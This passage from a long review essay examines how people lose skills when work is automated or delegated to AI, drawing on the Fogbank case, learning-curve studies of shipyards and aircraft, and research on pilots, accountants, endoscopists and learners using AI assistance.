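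Los Alamos later reported that the new team had followed the old process as closely as it could reconstruct it, but the material did not always meet the standard. One of the ingredients had originally contained an impurity that the finished material needed, and modern purification removed it. The original makers had not recorded the need for this impurity because they had never known about it, and since their process worked, they had no reason to investigate.

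The same kind of failure occurred with the TEA laser, whose circuit diagrams did not show how long the wires should be. Better records would have saved the agency a good deal of trouble, but they could not have preserved a fact that nobody knew. Once the new team had found the cause, however, it could control the quality of the material better than the original makers had.

Fogbank shows that a rich country can lose a manufacturing skill in much less time than a career lasts. Only about a decade passed between the end of production and the start of the refurbishment programme. The country recovered the skill at a cost that was small beside its defence budget, but conditions for recovery were nearly ideal. The agency had some records, surviving samples to compare its results with, plenty of chemists and engineers, and suppliers who could still provide what it ordered.

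### How fast factories forget

Fogbank is a single case, and nobody measured how much its makers' skill had declined in any given year. Economists have come closer to measuring this in ordinary manufacturing, where companies record how many hours of labour each product takes.

Workers usually need fewer hours per unit as they gain experience. The traditional learning curve measures experience by the total number of units a factory has ever made, which can only go up, so it leaves no room for forgetting. To allow for it, economists let experience fade:

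K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K is the factory's stock of experience, q is the number of units it makes in a month, and λ is the share of last month's experience that survives. If λ is 1, no experience is lost.

The two versions differ most when production slows. Suppose a shipyard has launched four ships a month for years and λ is 0.75. Its experience levels off at 16 ships' worth, because at that point it forgets four ships' worth every month and gains four. If production drops to two ships a month, experience falls towards eight, even though the total number of ships built is still rising. If the hours per ship go up after such a slowdown, the fading version fits the data better, and the size of the increase helps to estimate λ.

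In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this method to Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Using monthly data from 16 yards, they found that a λ of about 0.75 fitted well. At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep about 3% of its experience (0.75¹² ≈ 0.032).

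Peter Thompson doubted that the rate of loss was this high. His paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) reanalyzed the wartime data and accounted for changes in what the yards were building. Workers need more hours when they switch to an unfamiliar type of ship, and an economist who overlooks the switch will mistake their inexperience for forgetting. Thompson estimated a much lower monthly loss of roughly 4% to 6%, which would leave a yard with between about 48% and 61% of its experience after a year.

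C. Lanier Benkard found a similar rate of loss in aircraft manufacturing. *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) studies the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner that Lockheed built between about 1970 and 1984. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, as a learning curve predicts, then rose when production slumped from around 40 aircraft a year in the mid-1970s to fewer than ten in 1978. Benkard estimated that about 61% of the company's experience survived from one year to the next, a loss of about 4% a month.

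The table compares the three estimates. Its last column is only an illustration, based on the assumptions that production stops for a year and that every doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%, a common rule of thumb.

| Study | Experience kept each month | Experience kept after a year | Labour per unit after a year's stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 75% | 3% | 3 times as much |
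| Thompson, Liberty ships | 94–96% | 48–61% | 17–27% more |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 96% | 61% | 17% more |

When a factory loses 39% of its experience in this sense, its workers perform as if they had built 39% fewer aircraft. This does not mean that they have forgotten 39% of how to build one. No shipyard in these studies forgot how to build a ship, and Lockheed kept delivering airliners.

A factory can lose experience because its workers get rusty or because they leave. Economists try to separate the two by accounting for the rates at which workers joined and left. Argote and her colleagues did this for the Liberty ships and still found forgetting, which suggests that departures did not explain the whole effect. Benkard thought turnover was an important cause at Lockheed, where layoffs did more damage than the departures alone would have done. Union rules let senior workers whose jobs were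 cut take over the jobs of junior ones, so a single layoff could leave several people doing unfamiliar work.

Late in the programme, Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar with a longer range, which could also explain some of the rise in labour. Benkard therefore allowed experience with one version to count only partly towards the other. He still found forgetting, so the new version did not account for the whole rise. It is harder to exclude the possibility that Lockheed, as companies often do, kept skilled workers during a slump when there was too little for them to do. This would raise the hours per unit even if nobody had forgotten anything.

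The effect on a society is much the same whether workers forget a skill or leave their jobs and stop using it. But many of the workers who left Lockheed presumably kept using their skills, since other American companies were also building aircraft. Measurements from a single company therefore probably overstate how fast a whole country loses skills.

### When production continues without people

In all the industrial cases, production stopped or shrank. Delegation is different, because machines would go on making ships, aircraft and medicines while people stopped taking part. Some of the historical evidence still applies, because whether a plant closes or a machine takes it over, its workers stop practising, beginners stop learning from them, and unwritten knowledge starts to disappear. The Fogbank case suggests that ten or twenty years would be enough to lose a specialised process if nobody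 tried to preserve it.

The measured rates of forgetting are harder to apply, because they describe workers who were practising less than before, and none of the programmes lasted more than about fifteen years. Extending a loss of 4% a month over forty years would leave about three billionths of the original experience, a figure with no practical meaning. People who have lost their speed still remember the main steps of a job, but no one has measured how long those memories last in a workforce that has stopped practising completely.

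Delegating the work to machines would also remove the signals that revealed these losses. Lockheed's managers could see labour hours rising, and the nuclear agency discovered that it could no longer make Fogbank when it needed more. If machines had been making Fogbank all along, the Navy would have received its warheads on time, and nobody would have noticed that people no longer knew how to make it.

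A skill delegated to machines is in one respect easier to relearn than one lost in a shutdown, as long as the machines still work. A closed plant leaves behind papers and perhaps some retired workers, while an automated plant that is still running has its equipment, its suppliers and a detailed record of every batch. If the Fogbank team could have watched a working production line and analysed its ingredients, it would probably have found the missing contaminant much sooner.

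If the machines failed, people could have to relearn technical work from a much worse position than in the Fogbank and Nth Country cases. The people who relearned how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, could call on working chemists, toolmakers and warhead engineers, and the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment had just finished doctorates at functioning universities. Both groups filled a single gap in a body of knowledge that was otherwise intact. If a society had delegated chemistry, toolmaking and the training of physicists as well, people in each field would need help from the others before they could relearn their own work. Tasmania is the only one of these cases in which a whole society may have lost several technologies together, and there is no sign that its people started making bone tools again in the thousands of years before Europeans arrived.

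## Skills of pilots, doctors and accountants who work with automation

Automated workplaces resemble delegation more than the historical cases do, because machines do much of the work while people supervise and take over when something goes wrong. Researchers have tested some of these people and interviewed others to find out whether they can still do the work themselves.

### Bainbridge's ironies

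In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why relying on people to take over from machines in an emergency might fail. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, who also had to watch the machines. Operators needed more skill in an emergency than in normal running, but they no longer got practice because the machines handled normal running.

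An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly, with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched the process for a long time may become a beginner again. In an emergency, such a person would also struggle to tell whether the swings came from the fault or from their own corrections.

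She expected knowledge to fade too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace this. Even a skilled person needs time to find out what a plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

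Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault, which hides the fault until it is out of control.

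Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators practise least. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had run them by hand, and that later generations would lack these skills. She had little direct evidence of skill loss in working operators, so this was mostly a prediction.

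### Airline pilots

About thirty years later, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a NASA simulator of the Boeing 747-400. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. All said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand and in navigating with radio beacons. But only two still sometimes flew with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make, and none practised navigating by beacon alone.

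The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well they flew arrivals and approaches with full automation and without the autopilot or flight director, although a study of 16 people could miss a moderate difference. They had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
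|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Almost all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what came next, even with the charts in front of them. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

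The experimenters also switched off the warning system and made some instruments give false readings. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots came close enough to stalling to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

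About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they follow along mentally while the computer navigates. That may be right, but an inattentive pilot could also perform badly in the experiment without having forgotten anything.

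The study's main weakness is that it had no earlier results from the same test for these pilots and no comparison group who had always flown without automation. Some of the pilots might have made the same errors twenty years before. The case that the pilots had forgotten skills rests partly on a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had mostly survived, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the aircraft had deteriorated significantly.

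Bainbridge expected both knowledge and physical skill to decline, and these findings support her more on knowledge than on physical skill. However, 11 of the 16 pilots in the later study at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, so they had some practice flying by hand.

### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a group of Finnish accountants who had to manage permanently without their software. Their firm had used a specialised program to account for fixed assets such as machinery, whose cost a company spreads over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return. If nobody adjusts for the difference, it builds up over the years and becomes very hard to trace. The program calculated both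 figures and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

The accountants then found that they often did not know how to calculate or report depreciation. They also did not know that the old program had automatically allocated certain depreciation differences to the assets. The planners had left this function out of the new system because they took it for a "luxury feature", and the accountants could not correct them. Nobody allocated the differences for two years after the change, and the accountants discovered the omission only when the balance sheets didn't match.

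Nobody had noticed the loss earlier because the program worked so well. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports, which included answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. The accountants paid little attention to the training seminars because they knew that an update would cover any change in tax law. They also hardly used the program's built-in guide to its reasoning. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a longer study of the same firm, found that neither workers nor managers may recognise this kind of loss while it is happening.

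The accountants recovered the skill by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, and comparing their own calculations with past results that were still in the old program. They also solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for one another. The firm sent them on courses run by the chamber of commerce and paid the program's makers for advice on the hardest cases. In November 2016, some experienced accountants were still struggling. Their manager hated the extra work but was glad that they could now tell when a number looked wrong. He still thought the firm should automate more, because its profit margins were too thin for so much manual work.

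The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Only three of the people interviewed for the first paper had used both systems. The two papers also differ on how long the firm used the program. The first gives over a decade and the second gives seven years. But the accountants' description of what happened is believable, because it was embarrassing for them and the missing allocations were a visible result.

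### Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI reduces skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

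Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without it. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% in relative terms. Park and colleagues fitted their model of disuse to this 21% fall.

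Budzyń and Romańczyk had expected a small effect at most. They said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that a fall of this size in several centres pointed to a real change in behaviour. Their paper suggests that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because doctors with decades of experience would hardly forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They might, however, search less carefully once they are used to a machine pointing adenomas out.

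### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

Anything else that changed when the AI arrived could also have caused the fall. The trial assigned patients to days with or without AI, but all the doctors used the AI, so there were no unexposed doctors to compare them with. One important change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

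Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall in adenoma detection remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

The fall was also much larger among the women in the group. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The women's decline accounts for about two thirds of the total, so the result depends heavily on five people. They may have had an unusually good autumn in 2021, in which case their rate would probably have fallen anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

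When the same doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. This drop is hard to explain by deskilling alone. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group have already got worse from using it on other days.

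A large American study makes it less likely that that explanation accounts for most of AI's benefit. The study, reported in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), compared 42 randomly selected veterans' health facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second. Doctors in the second group were not alternating between days with and without the device, so habits formed with it cannot explain their lower detection rate. The study did not test how well doctors who had the device would do without it.

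### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

The only long study of whether endoscopists lose skill after working with AI found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% got better even without AI, and the others stayed about the same.

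This study has weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system and that the study took place at only one centre. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to tiny growths. If so, the harm occurs while the AI is on and isn't a loss of skill. Since invasive cancers are generally harder to miss than small growths, the two groups of patients may also have differed in a way that the matching did not remove.

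As of October 2026, no study had clearly replicated the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from that month, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, and listed seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the other possible explanations. A trial could settle the matter by randomly giving AI to only some endoscopists, then testing all of them without it. Doctors in both the Polish and Japanese studies continued to do about half of the colonoscopies without AI, so neither study shows what would happen to doctors who stopped looking for adenomas themselves.

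### Why fear is weak evidence

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 on a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured worry, not whether skills had declined. A doctor who has never used AI might worry after reading about the Polish endoscopists.

People are also poor judges of gradual changes in their own performance. The Finnish accountants felt relaxed during the years they were losing their skill. In the American veterans' study, 40% of the endoscopists surveyed thought the AI had made no difference to how often they found adenomas. Facilities with the devices found adenomas in about one more patient in every 25 on average, a gain too small for one doctor to notice reliably. Doctors would probably also fail to notice a loss of that size.

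People who fear losing a skill they value may make an effort to keep it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual control.

### What the professions kept

The pilots and accountants could still do familiar tasks, such as steering an aircraft or entering figures into a program. They had trouble mainly with knowing what to do next and working out why something was wrong. These weaknesses make it harder to take over from a failed machine, because the failure is usually unfamiliar.

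The speed of the loss is much less certain. Four months without practice weakened the thinking skills of the pilots in the 1971 experiment, and the Polish endoscopists may have changed their habits within three months. Nobody can date the accountants' loss, because it was noticed only after the program was gone. The accountants are also the only group whose recovery anyone has followed. Researchers did not retest the airline pilots after a few weeks of practice, or the endoscopists after a period of working entirely without AI. If the endoscopists had only become less attentive, they might recover quickly.

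Each of these professions as a whole kept its knowledge. The accounting firm lost the ability to do a task that other people in Finland could still do, and it bought help from some of them. A director at the national association of accounting firms told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that, in principle, every accountant should be able to handle depreciation. Airlines similarly have instructors and simulators, and many endoscopists have never used AI. Medicine may even have gained from automation. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which interval cancers, those that appear between scheduled examinations, occurred at nearly half the earlier rate with AI-assisted colonoscopy. This, too, was a comparison with earlier practice, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

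Nearly everyone in these studies had learned the job before a machine took over part of it. The airline pilots had all trained to fly and navigate by hand, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that training. The Polish endoscopists had practised for nearly 28 years on average. Bainbridge would have called them the first generation, and she worried more about the people who come after them.

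There is very little evidence about these successors. One of the Finnish accountants is a case of never-skilling, because she had not handled fixed assets before the program arrived. An editorial on the American veterans' study, which Calafiore describes, warns that trainee endoscopists could come to depend on AI, and that it could hide gaps in their skill until it is taken away. But the only study of such trainees, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), looked back at the later independent work of six Polish endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better than those who had trained without it. With only six people, the difference could easily come from individual differences rather than the training.

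## Experiments that test what people learn with AI help

Researchers can also study people who have a machine's help from the start, unlike most of those pilots, doctors and accountants. They do this by teaching people something small and new. In the most useful experiments, they randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it.

Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked this comparison. The test without AI is necessary because people can produce excellent work with AI and learn nothing. For this reason, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, separates performance with AI from lasting competence. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 55 students. Those with AI scored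 89% on a programming task, and those without it scored 69%. On a quiz about the material straight afterwards, the students who had used AI scored 41% and the others 53%. The gap was about the same two days later, so the AI users had learned less rather than forgotten faster, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

### Answers and hints in mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems very like the practice ones.

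Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, based on GPT-4. A third set had a guided tutor based on the same model. Its instructions were to give hints without giving away the answer, and they included correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than with the textbook alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, the textbook classes averaged 32%, and the chatbot classes scored 17% lower, or about five percentage points. The tutor classes did about as well as the textbook classes, so the tutor raised practice scores without teaching the students more.

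Bastani and colleagues found little sign that students did worse because they had learned the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers, but its errors of logic on a practice problem made little difference to how students did on the matching exam problem. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that copying answers did most of the harm. Students who used the chatbot did not think they had learned any less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

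In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems online. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was given the correct solutions so that it wouldn't mislead them. After about ten minutes, the researchers took the AI away. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The AI users also skipped more problems.

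Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, and AI had helped weak participants pass. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the remaining people who had worked alone were probably the stronger group. A second experiment selected people by a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been chance. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying out of annoyance at losing the AI.

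In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI. But the people with AI had chosen how to use it. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, although both groups had practised without it. They were probably already better at fractions or more determined, even though the easy test beforehand had found no significant difference.

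### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

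The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to InfoQ (2026). AI saved about two minutes on average, which could have been chance. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, suggests that people learned to find faults by having to fix their own.

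Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
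| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. AI seems to have done no harm to people who kept asking how the code worked, but the groups are tiny and people weren't assigned to them. More curious programmers may have asked more questions, and may have learned more even without doing so.

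The quiz came right after a single short lesson, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin also gave people a chat assistant that helped only when asked. Many programmers now use coding agents, which do far more of the work unprompted, and Shen and Tamkin expect these to reduce learning further.

### Experiments in which AI helped

Other randomised experiments found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. The students took a test without AI straight afterwards, and those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a difference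 of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Cheating may explain some of the first result, since students in the AI group more often admitted breaking the rules of the test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain roughly in half. Nobody in either group broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating on that test cannot explain the smaller gain measured then.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments. On average, AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, about as much as the chatbot in the Turkish school lowered exam scores. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 58% of it. Harm is therefore not the usual result, but many of the 14 experiments tested AI that researchers or teachers had adapted for teaching, whereas most people who use AI at work want to get the work done.

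AI can produce good teaching material. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those who received no help improved by less than 2%. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that students did somewhat better on a delayed test when AI tutoring was part of an exercise programme that made them master each step, though the gain was only marginally significant.

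### Customer-service staff during outages

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI on the job comes from a non-randomised study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which covered 5,172 customer-support agents working for a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled improved by about 30%.

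The assistant occasionally broke down for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, staff worked faster than before they had it, whereas dependence on it should have made them slower. The improvement was larger among staff who had used the assistant for three months than among those who had used it for one. Only staff who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved.

This is encouraging because the assistant had been trained on the company's conversations, including those of its best staff. Its suggestions could convey some of their tacit knowledge, such as when to pause and sum up a customer's problem, and a worker who tried a suggestion could see how the customer reacted. Managers had previously reviewed only a few conversations a week and often just told people to work faster.

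But outages did not happen at random, and the estimated improvement was larger during them than when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant seems unlikely to make people faster, so the conversations during outages were probably different, perhaps easier. The economists could also measure only how long these conversations lasted, not whether the staff had solved the problem.

### Trainee doctors and practising lawyers

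Some medical trials have used AI to teach trainees. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised study of 12 trainee radiologists learning to read breast ultrasound scans. The average score was 38 for those who studied alone, 52 for those who had help from AI, and 54 for those taught by an expert. The study was too small to show whether AI or the expert taught better, but both were clearly better than studying alone.

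*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes surgical trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. The trainees had to make every stitch themselves, so the AI added instruction without taking away practice. They stayed ahead of other trainees in three tests without the guidance. *Application of an AI-enhanced interactive virtual clinical reasoning training system* found that trainee orthodontists analysed cases better after practising with AI, but it measured only immediate results.

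At least one longer trial has studied working professionals. According to Contractor and Reyes, the economist David Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, probably an entry for the same trial, describes a randomised experiment that ran from May to October 2025. Junior and expert lawyers drafted parts of patents and criticised existing drafts, with and without AI, and did these tasks twice.

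A randomised trial at the University of Minnesota's law school had a different result for beginners. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said on the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early in their work did better later when they worked without it. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the other students also used AI, as a final editor. The trial therefore compared two ways of using AI and did not show whether students would have learned more without AI.

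### Why the results differ

One reason is that some uses of AI replace the effort people learn from. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned learners to be steered towards different ways of using the same AI. In four of them, including the Turkish one, learners steered towards explanations, hints or taking notes scored higher on later tests. Random assignment makes this better evidence than comparing people who chose hints with people who chose answers. In one of the other two experiments, a specially designed tutor taught no more than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led learners to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, similarly links later skill more to how much people reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

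How people use the time AI saves them also matters. The American undergraduates spent the same total time studying with or without AI, but those with AI shifted some of it from writing to reading and searching. A student at home might instead stop studying once the essay is finished. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. In that study, AI users did as well in exams as other pupils if they spent as long on their homework.

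The evidence on novices and experts is contradictory. Less skilled customer-service staff gained the most while the AI was working, yet only the senior patent lawyers did better afterwards. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults with less education kept a modest gain in a follow-up immediately after losing the AI. The gain for more educated adults could have been chance. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes research on 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without it, while experienced ones took slightly longer over routine tasks. This research was not a randomised experiment, and it measured how people worked without ChatGPT rather than what they had learned.

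These results might be consistent with each other if people learn from AI when they can tell whether its suggestions are good, but this explanation is untested. A senior lawyer can judge a draft from experience, and a customer-service worker can watch a customer's reaction, but a junior lawyer may have neither kind of check. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that even an experienced professional becomes a learner again with an unfamiliar tool, as did the programmers who had to learn Trio.

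Nobody knows whether longer exposure makes the harm worse. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates learning a programming tool. Those who relied more on AI learned less, but they may have relied on it because they were struggling. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study in which people got worse at judging new claims without AI, but it had no comparison group, so boredom or harder claims could have caused the decline. In the customer-service study, longer use was associated with better performance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that the short randomised experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill, and cites another study that found neither harm nor benefit after the AI was removed.

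### From one learner to a whole field

To test whether AI would make a field lose its knowledge, researchers would have to randomly assign whole countries or professions to use AI or do without it, and keep them from exchanging people and ideas for several decades. No government would agree to this, and the AI would have changed many times before the results came in. Even the effects on one career take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that a junior programmer who learned badly in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035.

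The short-term results also cannot be compounded to predict losses over generations. If every generation learned 17% less than the one before, only about 16% of the original knowledge would remain after ten generations. But the Turkish students who used the chatbot still had teachers and textbooks unaffected by their lower scores, and a school that noticed the damage could change how it taught. The loss would compound only if today's weaker learners became worse teachers and nobody made up for it. An experiment lasting an hour or a week cannot test that, because the people who design the lesson and mark the answers already understand the subject.

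Average scores may also be the wrong measure. If learners copy the most skilled person, as in Henrich's model, a field could survive a fall in average skill as long as its best members stayed as good. Contractor and Reyes found that AI mainly changed scores in the middle of the range and left the top and bottom largely unchanged. But their top students were only the best on a short test of a new subject, and no experiment has followed the few people in a profession who will train the next generation.

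All the participants in these experiments were still trying to do a task themselves, with varying amounts of help. If machines did the work entirely, most people would have no task to practise on.

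## Human understanding where AI already does the mathematics, science and programming

By autumn 2026, machines were doing most of the work in some parts of mathematics. The mathematicians who used to do it still have their jobs and have tried to follow the machines' work. Their progress gives an idea of how quickly trained people can understand results that no person found. In laboratory science and programming, people still do or direct more of the work, and understanding is harder to measure.

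### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones, which people can also explain, defend and contest. Mathematicians rarely needed this distinction because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so precisely that software can reject any step that does not follow from the earlier ones. Someone who runs the check learns that the theorem is true but not why. Heidari and Mohseni add that even a mathematician who reads such a proof line by line may learn no more.

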